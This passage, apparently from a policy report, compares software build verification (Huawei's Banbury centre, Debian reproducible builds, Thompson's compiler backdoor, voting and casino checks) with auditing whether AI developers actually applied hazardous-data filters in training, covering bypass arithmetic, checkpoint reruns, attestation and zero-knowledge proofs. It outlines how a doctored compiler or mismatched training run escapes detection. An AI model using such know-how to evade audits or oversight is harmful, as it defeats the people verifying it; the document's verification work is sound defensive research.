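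Microsoft also lets governments see source code, through a secure website and at four centres where they can inspect it in more depth. Agencies can browse and search the code of products such as Windows online, and Microsoft usually requires them to do so before they visit a centre. But an agency that only reads the code online can't confirm that it matches the software it runs, just as the Banbury engineers couldn't in their early years.

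### The doctored compiler

Everyone who rebuilds a Debian package must use the same compiler version for their binaries to be comparable. If someone has doctored that compiler, they will all get the same doctored binary, so the comparison won't reveal the tampering. Kenichiro Muto and Kuniyasu Suzaki make this criticism in a paper covered in the June report from Reproducible Builds, warning that rebuilding "may reproduce unintended or compromised builds without detection". They propose recording which files a build opens, so that outsiders can check the record without rebuilding the package.

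Reading the compiler's source code may not expose the problem either. Ken Thompson, one of the creators of the Unix operating system, explained why in *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, his 1984 lecture on receiving the Turing Award. His example was a program that checks passwords, but the attack works just as well on the keypad lock:

1. The attacker adds two instructions to the compiler's source code. One tells it to insert the secret code 7391 whenever it compiles the keypad program. The other tells it to insert both instructions whenever it compiles a compiler.
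2. The attacker builds the compiler once from this altered source code and installs the resulting binary.
3. The attacker deletes both instructions from the source code.

Anyone who now reads the source code of the keypad program and the compiler will find nothing wrong. Rebuilding the compiler from its clean source does not help, because people normally compile a new version of a compiler with the old one, and the doctored binary detects what it is compiling and puts both instructions back. Thompson concluded that "you can't trust code that you did not totally create yourself".

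David A. Wheeler, an American computer scientist, published a practical reply in 2005 and developed it in his 2009 doctoral dissertation. He called it diverse double-compiling. Let A be the suspect compiler's binary and s its source code, and let T be an independent compiler from somebody else. Write A(s) for the binary that A produces from s. The inspector then takes three steps:

1. Compile the suspect's source code with the independent compiler: X = T(s).
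2. Compile the same source code again with the result: Y = X(s).
3. Compare Y with A, byte for byte.

X will not look like A, because T translates code differently. But if A is also a faithful translation of s, the two must do the same thing when given the same input. Suppose also that A was originally built by compiling s with itself, so that A(s) = A. Then Y = X(s) = A(s) = A, and the files match. If A contains Thompson's trick, T is unlikely to copy it into X. Y will then be clean and differ from A, which exposes the attack.

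To escape detection, the attacker would also have to plant a matching trick in T. The inspector can make that harder by choosing a compiler with a different maker or history. Wheeler showed that his method works on real software by using an Intel compiler to check the compiler GCC. Another defence is to build up the compiler from a tiny program. Since 2023, the operating system GNU Guix has been able to start from a 357-byte program that a person can check by hand, although it still needs larger programs to run the process.

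Wheeler's method shows only that a compiler matches its source code, so somebody still has to read that code. It also works only if the compiler gives the same output every time, and some of Huawei's tools did not.

### When the laboratory makes the binary

The US Election Assistance Commission, a federal agency, certifies voting systems for the states that want it. Its *Testing and Certification Program Manual* requires a "trusted build", in which an approved test laboratory compiles the reviewed code itself while someone from the manufacturer watches. The laboratory proceeds as follows:

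1. It reviews the source code and records a fingerprint of every file.
2. It completely erases a computer and installs the build tools. It gets any standard commercial software from an outside supplier and not from the manufacturer.
3. It checks that the source files still have the same fingerprints, loads them and archives a copy of the whole disk, so that somebody can repeat the build later.
4. It builds the binary, records its fingerprint and makes the installation disks.
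5. It tests the voting system with this binary installed, and deposits a copy in an approved repository.

This avoids unexplained differences, because the laboratory's binary is the official one and there is no earlier version to compare it with. Timestamps therefore do no harm, and the manufacturer's build process can even be somewhat unpredictable, as long as it works on a clean machine. Erasing the computer removes leftover files like those on Huawei's machines, and a laboratory that has received only part of the code will usually find out when the build fails.

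This method requires everyone to trust the laboratory, which the manufacturer pays, and the laboratory's compiler could still be tampered with. The archived disk lets another authorised body check the work, but the public cannot, because the code is secret. The method is also slow, since a changed version generally has to go back to the laboratory, and this discourages small repairs.

A trusted build does not by itself ensure that polling stations use the right binary. Election officials also have to protect the disks and the machines, and compare the fingerprints when they install the software. In 2021 the clerk of Mesa County, Colorado, let an unauthorised person attend while state officials installed a trusted build. Copies of the voting system's hard drives later appeared online. The state could no longer vouch for the equipment, so it barred the county from using it, even though nobody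 had shown that the vote-counting software differed from the trusted build.

### Fingerprints on the casino floor

The owner of a slot machine has a motive to replace its software after approval. In 1989 Nevada regulators accused an operator, American Coin, of using altered chips that stopped video poker machines from dealing winning royal flushes. Reading the approved source code would not have revealed the change, because it was made in the chips.

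Nevada's Gaming Control Board checks gambling machines after casinos install them. The manufacturer submits its program for testing and approval, and the board keeps the fingerprint of the approved version. Inspectors can then visit a casino, calculate the fingerprint of the program in a machine and compare the two. If they differ, the inspectors don't need to know why, because only the approved version is allowed.

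This requires a much better fingerprint than the sum of the bytes, since a cheat could raise one byte and lower another to keep the total the same. For programs stored on modern media, Nevada's technical standards require a check with an error rate below 1 in 10^38. A 128-bit fingerprint has 2^128 possible values, or about 3.4 × 10^38, so it meets that limit.

The machine must also check its own program and must not run it if it has been altered. But a cheat who can replace the whole program may be able to replace the self-check too. GLI-11, a standard from the testing company Gaming Laboratories International that many regulators use, therefore requires a way to check the program from outside the machine.

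An outside check is only as trustworthy as the people and tools that carry it out. In the early 1990s Ronald Harris, an engineer at the Gaming Control Board, rigged slot machines to pay out when a player inserted coins in a particular pattern. By most accounts he planted the changes with the equipment inspectors used to test the machines.

Comparing fingerprints takes minutes, but somebody has to reach each machine and the regulator has to approve every update. The comparison shows only that the installed file is the approved one. If the laboratory approved a binary without compiling it from the source code, matching fingerprints in every casino would not show which source code the binary was built from.

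### Where Banbury fits

The centre tried to do what Debian's rebuilders do, but with secret code, on a build process that could not support it.

| Condition | Debian | Voting laboratory | Casino inspection | Banbury in 2018 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Source code is complete | A match confirms it | The laboratory builds from what it holds | Not checked | Probably, but unconfirmed for most products |
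| Toolchain is known | Recorded for each build | Installed by the laboratory | Not checked | No reliable record |
| Build repeats | Yes, for most packages | Not needed for the official build | Not checked | Achieved for one product |
| Binary is the one in use | Yes, if users install the confirmed file | Yes, if officials check fingerprints | Yes, for the machines inspected | No British operator could install the matched version |

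Debian recorded its toolchains and spent years removing differences between builds before it made reproducible builds compulsory. British officials asked Huawei for matching builds before this groundwork was done, and the failed attempts revealed how much was missing. Huawei had contact with people who knew how to do this work, since Levsen lists it among the participants in the Reproducible Builds project's summits.

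In 2022, the NCSC recommended published fingerprints to operators. These would have been easier to provide, but they would not have shown which source code produced the binary.

The voting laboratories' method might have suited Huawei's disorderly builds better. The centre itself could have built each British release on a clean machine and allowed operators to install only those builds. It would still have needed complete source code and had to account for the finished components that Huawei's circular dependencies required. Its staff of fewer than 40 would also have had to produce every urgent security update for several national networks. If one of their builds had brought down a network, the British government would have faced the liability for commercial losses that Darroch had wanted to avoid in 2013.

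## Where could an audited data filter and the real training run come apart?

An auditor who has approved a data filter knows how it treats a document, but not whether the developer ran that filter, with the same settings, on all the model's training data. Many of the faults the centre found in Huawei's builds have close equivalents in AI training, and most of these could happen by accident.

### Matching the parts

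With Huawei's software, the source code S and the toolchain E went into a build B, which produced the binary: D = B(S, E). Training a model on filtered data takes two steps. The filter F, run with settings s, turns the raw corpus C into a filtered corpus K. The training run T then turns K into the weights W:

K = F(C, s)

W = T(K, E)

Here E stands for the training program, its settings and the chips it runs on. The parts correspond roughly as follows:

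| Huawei's software | AI model |
| --- | --- |
| Source code | Filter code and raw corpus |
| Toolchain and its settings | Word list, classifier and threshold; training program |
| Build | Filtering, then the training run |
| Binary | Weights |
| Copy installed in a British network | Model that answers users |

An auditor learns less from reading a data filter's code than the evaluators in Banbury learned from reading Huawei's, because part of the filter can be a trained model. O'Brien and colleagues trained their classifier on 198,184 documents. The code that calls such a classifier may be only a few lines long, but the classifier's weights determine the decision about each document. An auditor therefore has to test and approve a particular copy of the classifier.

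A filter also leaves no trace of itself in the finished product, because it only keeps some documents away from the model, whereas source code is compiled into the binary. O'Brien and colleagues released one model trained on unfiltered text and several trained on filtered text, all with the same design and number of weights. If one of those model files were mislabelled, it would look normal until someone tested what the model knew.

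### Six possible breaks

| What could go wrong in training | What happened at Huawei |
| --- | --- |
| The auditor sees only part of the corpus | The centre received only part of the code until 2017 |
| The developer runs another version of the filter, or another threshold | Components with the same version number differed |
| Data added later never passes through the filter | A 2019 patch added a command that switched off a product's backup protections |
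| The run starts from an older, unfiltered checkpoint | Some new releases contained older components than the releases they replaced |
| Several versions of the model differ | Four operators used five versions of the 5G base station |
| Users get a different model from the audited one | No British operator could install the version that matched |

Developers are unlikely to show an auditor the whole corpus, and few auditors could read it. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) puts that model's training text at more than 10 trillion tokens. The auditor would have to work from samples, which can mislead. Chen and colleagues first compared several classifiers on test documents written by a language model. The best, a large model following written instructions, scored 0.96 on a measure that combines missed documents with false alarms, where 1 is perfect. A small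 model trained on labelled examples scored 0.94. But when the researchers used the two together to filter real training data, the resulting model did slightly better on hazardous questions than a model trained with no filter. They suspected that real documents differed too much from the artificial ones. An auditor with only the artificial documents could have approved that combination.

A filter's settings can change after an auditor approves it. Chen and colleagues chose a threshold of 0.939. If someone swapped two digits and ran the filter at 0.993, it would keep a document that scored 0.96 instead of removing it, even though the code would be the same code the auditor had read. A developer may also have reasons to change the filter deliberately. The researchers used the small model because the large one was too expensive to run over the whole corpus. They also found that the main drawback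 of filtering too strictly was weaker performance in ordinary chemistry and biology, which gives a commercial developer a motive to loosen the threshold late in a project.

One model can have two filters. For one of their models, O'Brien and colleagues applied the word list alone to the main corpus, and the word list followed by the classifier to the last 50 billion tokens. They documented this, but in a less careful organisation the only record might be a folder named "filtered". Such a name can mislead, as in Huawei's code, where a function called `SAFE_LIBRARY_memcpy` was not safe.

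Training data can also arrive late in development. According to OpenAI, its web crawling for GPT-6 Astra ran until about May 2026, but the latest training data dates from 6 August, four weeks before the model went on sale in the European Union. OpenAI also used conversations from its products, material from contractors, and synthetic data, meaning content generated by AI models. The sources of synthetic data included three earlier GPT models and some specialised ones, a few of them from other companies. Synthetic data could reintroduce facts that a filter had removed, because an older model trained on unfiltered text can reproduce them. OpenAI describes the whole text mixture, including the synthetic part, as "filtered for quality and safety", but does not say whether it applied the same filter to every source.

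Developers sometimes train a new model starting from an existing one instead of from random weights. Google DeepMind (2026) describes Gemini Robotics ER 2, a model for robots, as based on Gemini 3.5 Flash, with extra datasets on reasoning about the physical world. It refers readers to the earlier model's documentation for how it processed the data. Google (2026) describes Gemini 3.5 Flash as based on Gemini 3 Pro. If an auditor approved a new filter for the extra robot data, that approval would not cover the data used to train the earlier models. Google states that Gemini 3 Pro did not start from an earlier model, and OpenAI states the same about GPT-6 Astra, but outsiders cannot verify either claim.

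A model is also rarely a single file. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 says that the company takes snapshots during training and keeps several versions, including one without safeguards. Anthropic normally tested the final snapshots. xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025) reports tests on a "near-final release checkpoint", so the tested weights differed slightly from the ones users received. Companies also update models under the same name. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that its comparison scores for older models may come from later versions than those it tested at launch. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, however, have the same weights and differ only in their safeguards, so separate products need not require separate audits.

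Finally, the company can alter a model's behaviour between the weights and the user. *Behold Mythos!*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that when Anthropic launched the earlier Claude Fable 5, it deliberately made the model less effective on requests about building highly capable AI. Anthropic could do this by rewriting the prompt, adjusting the model's internal signals as it ran, or adding a small set of extra trained weights. The system card disclosed the practice, but users were not notified when it happened. Anthropic has since modified the practice. The measure made the model less useful, not more dangerous, but an auditor who had examined only the original weights would have missed part of what shaped those answers.

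Any of these mismatches can happen without deception, but a dishonest developer could also exploit one and call it a mistake. If the company's honest runs often had such mistakes, the auditor would struggle to tell deliberate mismatches from accidental ones, as the centre did with Huawei's disorderly builds.

### What a small bypass does

As a hypothetical example, suppose a corpus contains one billion documents, of which one million (0.1 per cent) are hazardous. The filter catches 95 per cent of the hazardous documents it processes. If it processes every document, 50,000 hazardous ones remain.

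Now suppose that 5 per cent of the corpus bypasses the filter, perhaps because one folder arrived late, and that hazardous documents are spread evenly. The bypassed part contains 50,000 hazardous documents, all of which stay in the training data. The filter screens the other 950,000 and misses 5 per cent of them, or 47,500. The total left in is 97,500, almost twice as many as when the filter screens the whole corpus.

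In general, if H is the number of hazardous documents, r the share the filter catches and b the share of the corpus that bypasses it, the number left is H × [b + (1 − b)(1 − r)]. The better the filter, the greater the relative damage from a bypass:

| Hazardous documents the filter catches | Left with no bypass | Left with a 5% bypass | Increase |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 95% | 50,000 | 97,500 | About 2 times |
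| 99% | 10,000 | 59,500 | About 6 times |
| 99.9% | 1,000 | 50,950 | About 51 times |

An auditor who spent months improving the filter from 95 to 99.9 per cent would gain little if nobody checked for late folders.

Hazardous documents are also unlikely to be spread evenly. If the late folder held scientific papers and contained half of all the hazardous documents, 500,000 would bypass the 95 per cent filter and another 25,000 would pass through it undetected. The training data would then contain 525,000 hazardous documents, more than ten times the number the auditor expected.

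The developer might not notice from the totals that some documents had bypassed the filter. O'Brien and colleagues' word list removed 8.42 per cent of the documents in their main corpus. If a representative 5 per cent of that corpus had bypassed the list, the figure would have been about 8 per cent, and nobody would find that suspicious without knowing what figure to expect.

The example shows only how far the training data can differ from what the auditor approved. Twice as many hazardous documents do not necessarily make a model twice as dangerous, because many may repeat the same facts, and a few detailed ones may matter more than thousands of vague ones.

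### Where the comparison with software fails

An inspector can repeat a software build on ordinary computers, but no inspection body has the hardware to repeat the training of a leading model. Mathrubhumi (2026), an Indian news outlet citing Fortune, reports that OpenAI used more than 100,000 graphics processors at a site in Texas for the main phase of GPT-6 Astra's training.

Filtering takes much less computation than training. O'Brien and colleagues estimate that their classifier used 0.83 per cent as much computation as training the model, and the whole filtering run took about a day and a half on 80 processors. So an auditor with access to the raw corpus might be able to repeat the filtering, K = F(C, s), but would still have no proof that the training run used K.

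Even an auditor who could afford to repeat the training run would probably not get the same weights. Computers round the results of arithmetic, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. In the usual 64-bit format, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. Thousands of chips may add their results in a different order each time. Each training step starts from the weights produced by the previous one, so a tiny difference can grow. If it doubled every thousand steps (an invented rate), a difference of one part in 10^16 would become as large as the weights after about 53,000 steps.

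Engineers can force a fixed order of calculation, which usually slows training, but an auditor would then also need matching hardware and software. Without these measures, two honest training runs could differ in nearly every one of their billions of weights, leaving the inspector no unchanged part to compare. In the keypad example, the build time changed four bytes at the end of the file, and the inspector could explain them. The centre's standard of equivalence has no obvious counterpart for training runs.

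A model's weights are also much harder to examine than a binary. The HCSEC Oversight Board could report how many unsafe function calls a base station's binary contained, because each call is an instruction that an engineer can find. No group of weights corresponds to a document on growing viruses, although researchers can work out some of what a model has learned.

Questioning the trained model gives only limited evidence of whether the developer used the filter. In ordinary tests, O'Brien and colleagues found that filtering did about as well as existing methods that suppress dangerous knowledge after training, so a low score could come from either. A high score doesn't prove that the developer skipped the filter. Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.1 could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon, but the model might have learned this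 from documents that a filter missed, or worked it out from ordinary science.

Auditing training data is easier than auditing Huawei's code in one respect, because every line of the code mattered, while one stray document among a billion will usually change a model very little. An auditor could therefore accept a small, measured error in the filtered corpus, which would make no sense for a program that controls access.

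### What developers disclose about their filters

O'Brien and colleagues have disclosed the most. They released their code, datasets and models, so an outsider can check whether the filter produces the published corpus, and test models trained with and without the filter. But the outsider would have to retrain a particular model to confirm that it came from that corpus, or else trust the researchers. A model with 6.9 billion weights is small enough that a well-funded laboratory could at least consider retraining it.

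Chen and colleagues explain their method and results in some detail, but they do not say whether Anthropic used the filter for any Claude model it released. Their post is therefore evidence only that the company can filter hazardous data.

*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) describes a way to filter individual tokens rather than whole documents. The researchers filtered out medical content and found that a model with 1.8 billion weights would need about 7,000 times as much computation to reach the same level in medicine as it would on unfiltered data. The effect grew with model size. If developers adopt this method, a list of the documents in a corpus will no longer be enough to show what the model was trained on, because the filter works inside each document.

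Documents about commercial models contain much less. These are their descriptions of how the developers prepared the training data:

| Model | Date | What the developer says about filtering |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI's open-weight model | August 2025 | Removed harmful content, especially on biosecurity, with filters from GPT-4o |
| Gemini 2.5 Deep Think | August 2025 | Used "safety filtering" among other techniques |
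| Gemini 3.7 Flash | August 2026 | Based on Gemini 3.6 Flash |
| Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 | September 2026 | Used several filtering methods, "including deduplication and classification" |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | Used a data processing pipeline, partly to reduce personal information |

The statement about OpenAI's open-weight model, quoted in Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025), is the most specific. It names the hazardous subject and the origin of the filter. But the filter came from an older model, so an auditor would want to know whether OpenAI had changed it and whether it still worked on newer data. The entry on safety filtering comes from Google's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card*. A year later, the training dataset entry in Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.7 Flash* (2026) only names the earlier model. Anthropic's "classification" could mean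 a classifier for weapons-related text or one for spam.

None of these statements includes a threshold, the number of documents removed or a fingerprint of the filtered corpus, so an outsider cannot use them to confirm that the developer applied a filter. The developers may well be filtering carefully. Stella Biderman, one of O'Brien's co-authors, told Fortune that the large companies could certainly do this kind of work, "and who knows if they do it". She attributed their silence to competition and worries about copyright.

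The European Union's AI Act now requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content, although mainly for purposes other than auditing filters. Enforcement began on 2 August 2026. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) describes the aim as transparency that helps people exercise their rights, especially over copyright and personal data. In OpenAI's completed form for GPT-6 Astra, the section on data processing covers copyright and the removal of illegal content. Much hazardous biology is legal to publish, so it falls under neither. OpenAI wrote "N/A" in the optional space at the end of the form for other information about data processing.

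The AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin grades these summaries. Its *GPAI Training Transparency* gives GPT-6 Astra a C+ for transparency and a D+ for usefulness, and Claude Fable 5.1 a C and a D+. Apertus, from the Swiss AI Initiative, gets an A and an A+, so better summaries are possible. The lab had found 80 summaries but none for 46 other models that it believes need one, including OpenAI's open-weight model. The lab's earlier *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) had also found the information "generally not sufficiently detailed". The grades assess only the description, so a summary with an A+ could still differ from the actual training, just as Huawei's developers were not following the process that the company presented in Shanghai.

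The summaries can also lag behind the models. Mondaq's *European Commission releases mandatory template for public disclosure of AI training data* explains that a developer who trains a model further after its release must update the summary every six months, or sooner if the change is material. A company that substantially modifies someone else's model reports only the data it added. OpenAI's summary for GPT-6 Astra covers "all subsequent releases in the model lifecycle", so the phrase "filtered for quality and safety" applies to data that OpenAI may not yet have collected.

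## What could show that the filter was used in the training run?

The auditor has to establish separately that the approved filter produced the filtered corpus K and that the weights W were trained on K. The first is fairly easy because a filter like the one O'Brien and colleagues built evaluates each document on its own. Anyone who holds K can run the approved filter over it again, and it should remove nothing. The auditor needs the raw corpus only to check whether the developer removed more than it admitted.

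This check needs a large sample. In the example where 5 per cent of the corpus bypassed the filter, the filter would have caught 47,500 of the documents that bypassed it, or about one in every 21,000 documents left in the corpus. An auditor who tried 300 random documents would have less than a 2 per cent chance of finding one. With 63,000 documents the chance rises to 95 per cent, and running the filter over the whole corpus should take no more computation than it did the first time. A few documents may score just above the threshold on one machine and just below it on another, so the auditor should allow for some borderline cases.

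The second link is hard to establish because no auditor can repeat the whole training run of a leading model. But the three approaches used for ordinary software have counterparts here. An auditor could repeat parts of the run and compare the results, take part in the run itself, or check the finished model.

### Sealing the corpus

The stronger methods start with a commitment, which the developer can give the auditor before training without sharing any of the text. To make it, the developer calculates a fingerprint of every document, then a fingerprint of each pair of fingerprints, and repeats the pairing until only one is left. Cryptographers call this structure a Merkle tree and the last fingerprint its root. The root is typically 32 bytes long, and changing one letter in one document changes it.

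Later, the developer can prove that a particular document belongs to the sealed corpus by showing the document and the fingerprints that are combined with its own at each level of the tree. In a corpus of a billion documents, that takes 30 fingerprints, or less than a kilobyte.

A root identifies the exact corpus, but it doesn't show that the training run used it. *Utility-Aware Data Pricing* (2026) describes a ledger that links a dataset's root to fingerprints of the model's starting and final weights, but acknowledges that an intact ledger doesn't prove the training was done correctly. Under the scheme in *Attesting LLM Pipelines* (2026), the developer signs claims about its data, code, settings and chips, and ties them to the fingerprint of the released model file. This prevents anyone from passing the claims off as belonging to a different model, but the claims could still be false.

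### Rerunning random segments

*Proof-of-Learning* (2021), by Hengrui Jia and colleagues, proposed a way to show who had trained a model. The trainer saves checkpoints during the run and records the data and settings used between them. A checker loads one checkpoint, repeats the training up to the next and compares the results. Repeating a few stretches takes much less computation than repeating the whole run. Other researchers soon found ways to forge such records. Some of these methods relied on the trainer's freedom to choose the starting weights or the order of the data.

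Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, turned from who had trained a model to what data they had used. Their procedure takes away most of that freedom:

1. The developer calculates a fingerprint of every document and derives a random seed from all of them together.
2. The seed determines both the starting weights and the order of the documents. Changing a single bit of one document produces a completely different order.
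3. The developer trains the model and saves checkpoints along the way.
4. The auditor receives the data, code and checkpoints, recalculates the seed, confirms the order and reruns some of the segments between checkpoints.

Without the second step, a dishonest developer could train on one corpus and later construct a different, harmless-looking one that seemed to produce the same weights.

The developer must not know in advance which segments the auditor will rerun. In *SciCheck* (2026), a framework for checking scientists' training runs, the trainer first commits to each segment's starting state, data and final weights on a public ledger. The random numbers that select the segments are generated only afterwards, for example from the ledger's next entry.

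Suppose a share f of the segments used unfiltered data, and the auditor reruns n segments chosen at random. The auditor misses all the affected segments with probability (1 − f)^n, and so reruns at least one with probability 1 − (1 − f)^n. If f is 1 per cent and n is 300, that probability is about 95 per cent.

| Segments with unfiltered data | Chance that 300 checks hit one | Checks needed for a 95% chance |
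| --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | Over 99.99% | 29 |
| 1% | 95% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 26% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 3% | 29,956 |

The number of checks hardly depends on the length of the run, which helps with very large models. Dividing the run into more segments reduces how much training the checks repeat, but the developer has to store more checkpoints. With 30,000 segments, 300 checks repeat 1 per cent of the training, and the developer has to keep 30,000 checkpoints. Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, put one copy of a model with 405 billion weights at about 810 gigabytes. The full set would take up about 24 petabytes, even without the extra data that a training program needs to resume.

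Random checks are likely to miss unfiltered data that was added all at once. If a folder added late affected only 0.1 per cent of the segments, 300 checks would miss it about three times in four. Choi and colleagues therefore also looked for segments in which the weights had moved unusually far. They trained GPT-2, a small language model with 124 million weights, and secretly added data to one of its 18 segments. Adding 5 per cent of computer code, or 50 per cent more ordinary web text, produced a visible jump that showed which segment to rerun. They concede that their method would not detect a modest amount of data added to a few segments. An auditor of a filter could improve the chance of detection by always rerunning the segments where the developer introduced a new data source.

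### What a rerun has to detect

Picking an affected segment helps only if the rerun differs enough for the auditor to notice. Choi and colleagues measure the distance between the developer's reported weights and the auditor's, and divide it by the average distance the weights moved during the segment. Suppose the weights move 100 units and two honest reruns end 2 units apart because of rounding, so the auditor accepts any difference up to 5. If unfiltered documents shift the result by 1 unit, the segment passes even though the auditor picked the right one. If only one document in 20,000 should have been removed, the effect of leaving such documents in could easily be that small.

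Much of the work since 2023 has tried to remove this tolerance. In *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024) trained the same models on three types of Nvidia chip. Runs on the same type matched exactly, but runs on different types did not, even with the same software and random seed, because the chips add numbers in different orders.

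In their solution, both sides calculate with extra digits and then round. This removes most tiny differences, but not when two results fall on either side of a rounding boundary. For example, 2.4999 rounds to 2, while 2.5001 rounds to 3. The trainer therefore logs which way it rounded in doubtful cases, and the auditor rounds the same way. The method gave identical weights on all three types of chip, both when training an image model with 23 million weights and when fine-tuning GPT-2 (training it further on a small amount of text). The auditor needed only about 20 corrections per training step. The trainer's work took 1.2 to 1.4 times as long as normal.

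If honest repeats of a training run give exactly the same results, the developer and the auditor need to compare only fingerprints of their checkpoints. If the final fingerprints differ, they compare the ones halfway through, then repeat the process in whichever half contains the first difference. With 18,000 checkpoints, they need at most 15 comparisons to find the first one that differs. But in Srivastava and colleagues' method, the auditor first repeats the whole training run, which is not feasible for a leading model.

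*OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) removes the need for the rounding log by fixing the order of every calculation on every type of machine. The model, from the company Gensyn, has 1.61 billion weights and was trained for about four weeks on 48 chips. Anyone can replay one of its training steps on an ordinary computer and should get exactly the same bits, so even one undeclared document in that step would show up. The run had roughly 85,000 steps, and the company wants many volunteers to divide them up, much as Debian's rebuilders do with packages.

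Exact repeatability made training take about five times as long as it would have with ordinary software. Partly for that reason, Gensyn used about a tenth as much text as the makers of a comparable open model, and Open-1B does worse on standard tests. The published checkpoints are 100 steps apart, which gives about 850 segments, so rerunning 300 of them would take over a third of the original computation. Gensyn also describes the library that fixes the order of calculation as proprietary, and an auditor who can't read it has a problem similar to that of the doctored compiler.

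Requiring the auditor to use the developer's type of chip takes much less computing. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues report that making training repeatable on fixed hardware added 1.6 to 8.2 per cent to the time for a model with 7 billion weights on eight chips. They warn that some ways of dividing a larger model among chips add far more. Research on running finished models, which is simpler than training them, also supports fixing the hardware. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) reports identical results from different chips of the same type when the software and the division of work were also the same. The problem is only partly solved across chip types. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) achieved exact matches across three generations of Nvidia chips, but only for one kind of calculation within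 the model.

*Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) applies the idea of reproducible builds to AI and asks which parts of the process need to be repeatable for a given purpose. For a filter audit, the filter and the sampled training steps must be repeatable, but the model's answers to users need not be.

Developers also have their own reasons to want exact repeatability. *OpGuard* (Zhou, Zhao and colleagues), a project of the University of Michigan and the Chinese company ByteDance, compares production training runs bit by bit to find bugs and faulty hardware. If this becomes normal practice, good engineering could produce the records an auditor needs as a side effect, as the Oversight Board thought it should at Huawei.

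### A cheaper record, and who can see it

Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*, reduce the overhead by recording every step but replaying only a few. A program running alongside the training records a fingerprint of each batch of data and a compressed measurement of the weights. Each record depends on the one before, so nobody can replace one unnoticed. The program also replays a random 1 per cent of the steps during the run. For models of up to 2 billion weights, it made training take at most 1.19 times as long and use at most 1.11 times as much memory.

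A checker can later test whether a particular text was in the training data. An auditor with a list of the documents the filter rejected could use this to look for them, although a reworded copy would probably go undetected. In tests on a model with 100 million weights, the system almost always caught undeclared data when there was enough of it to matter.

The weak point is that the replays run on the developer's own computers. The fast version also relies on a disguised program that the developer supposedly can't alter or imitate. Liu and Sharma call this an engineering assumption. It may be reasonable for academics competing on a public leaderboard, the system's intended use, but it is a strong assumption when the developer is a large company with billions of dollars at stake.

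Reruns by the auditor avoid this assumption but expose the developer's secrets. Choi and colleagues assume that the auditor may see the training data, weights and code, and suggest running the check on a computer cluster that both sides trust, with no outside connection. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rates partial reruns in this kind of data centre as moderately feasible within one to five years. For auditors without suitable chips, Choi and colleagues mention an alternative in which the developer reruns a chosen segment and saves more closely spaced checkpoints. The auditor repeats the procedure on the shorter segments between those checkpoints until they are small enough to check.

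A developer could in theory commit to a full set of consistent records for a run that never happened. To guard against this, *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* proposes devices that record the traffic between the machines during training. The auditor would then rerun random samples of that traffic in isolated rooms. The developer would have to make any forged records match evidence that somebody else had collected during the run.

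### Taking part in the filtering and the training

An auditor could also take part in the filtering, much as American voting laboratories build the official binary themselves:

1. The auditor checks the fingerprints of the filter's code, word list, classifier and threshold against the approved versions.
2. The filter runs over each data source on a clean machine, with the auditor present.
3. The auditor calculates the root of the output and keeps it.
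4. The training program checks every batch of data against that root and stops if something doesn't match.

The first three steps need little more than staff time and the filtering itself. The first stage of O'Brien and colleagues' filter runs on ordinary processors and is easy to split among many. But the auditor would have to come back for every new data source, and someone would still have to make sure that the developer runs the training program with the fourth step in it.

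The developer doesn't need to show the auditor its whole corpus. Lawfare describes how the non-profit OpenMined, the AI Security Institute and Anthropic demonstrated code that both sides could inspect. Unlike a human inspector, who can't forget a trade secret at will, such a program can retain and pass on only what the task requires.

Secure hardware could take over the fourth step. Some chips have a trusted execution environment, an area sealed off from the rest of the machine and its operator. When a program starts there, the chip computes the program's fingerprint and signs it with a key that the manufacturer certifies. Outsiders can check this signed statement, called an attestation. *Attestable Audits* (2025), by Schnabl and colleagues, uses the technique to test finished models, so that users can verify the result without seeing the model or the test data. The same technique could cover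 the filter, with the chip signing the root of the output, and then the training program, with the chip signing the roots of the corpus and the final weights.

The hardware exists, and *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes a sealed area that extends to several of Nvidia's current AI chips and the encrypted connections between them. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) notes that organisations can use such systems for training in the cloud. On older equipment, the sealed area is usually in the computer's main processor, which is too slow to train a large model. *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026) therefore describes a design in which an ordinary AI chip does the heavy computation and the sealed processor recalculates random samples of it, a much smaller-scale form of segment rerunning. No developer appears to have published an attestation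 for the pretraining of a leading model.

An attestation identifies the program that started, so the program itself has to fix the filter's settings and check the corpus. If it reads the threshold from an outside file, the chip can sign a valid statement about a run that used the wrong threshold. Everyone also has to trust the manufacturer. Srivastava and colleagues point out that the guarantees fail if an attacker extracts the signing key from even one chip, and in such an audit the developer often has the chips in its own building.

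### Proofs that reveal nothing else

A zero-knowledge proof would require less trust in either the auditor or the chip maker. *Founding Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training on Optimum Vicinity* (Tan, Gascón and colleagues, 2025) defines a zero-knowledge proof of training as one that shows a party trained a model correctly on a committed dataset, while revealing nothing more about the model or the data. Roughly, the developer turns the training calculation into a very large set of equations and produces a short proof that it has numbers that satisfy them all. A checker can test the proof without seeing the numbers, and a false proof has only a negligible chance of passing.

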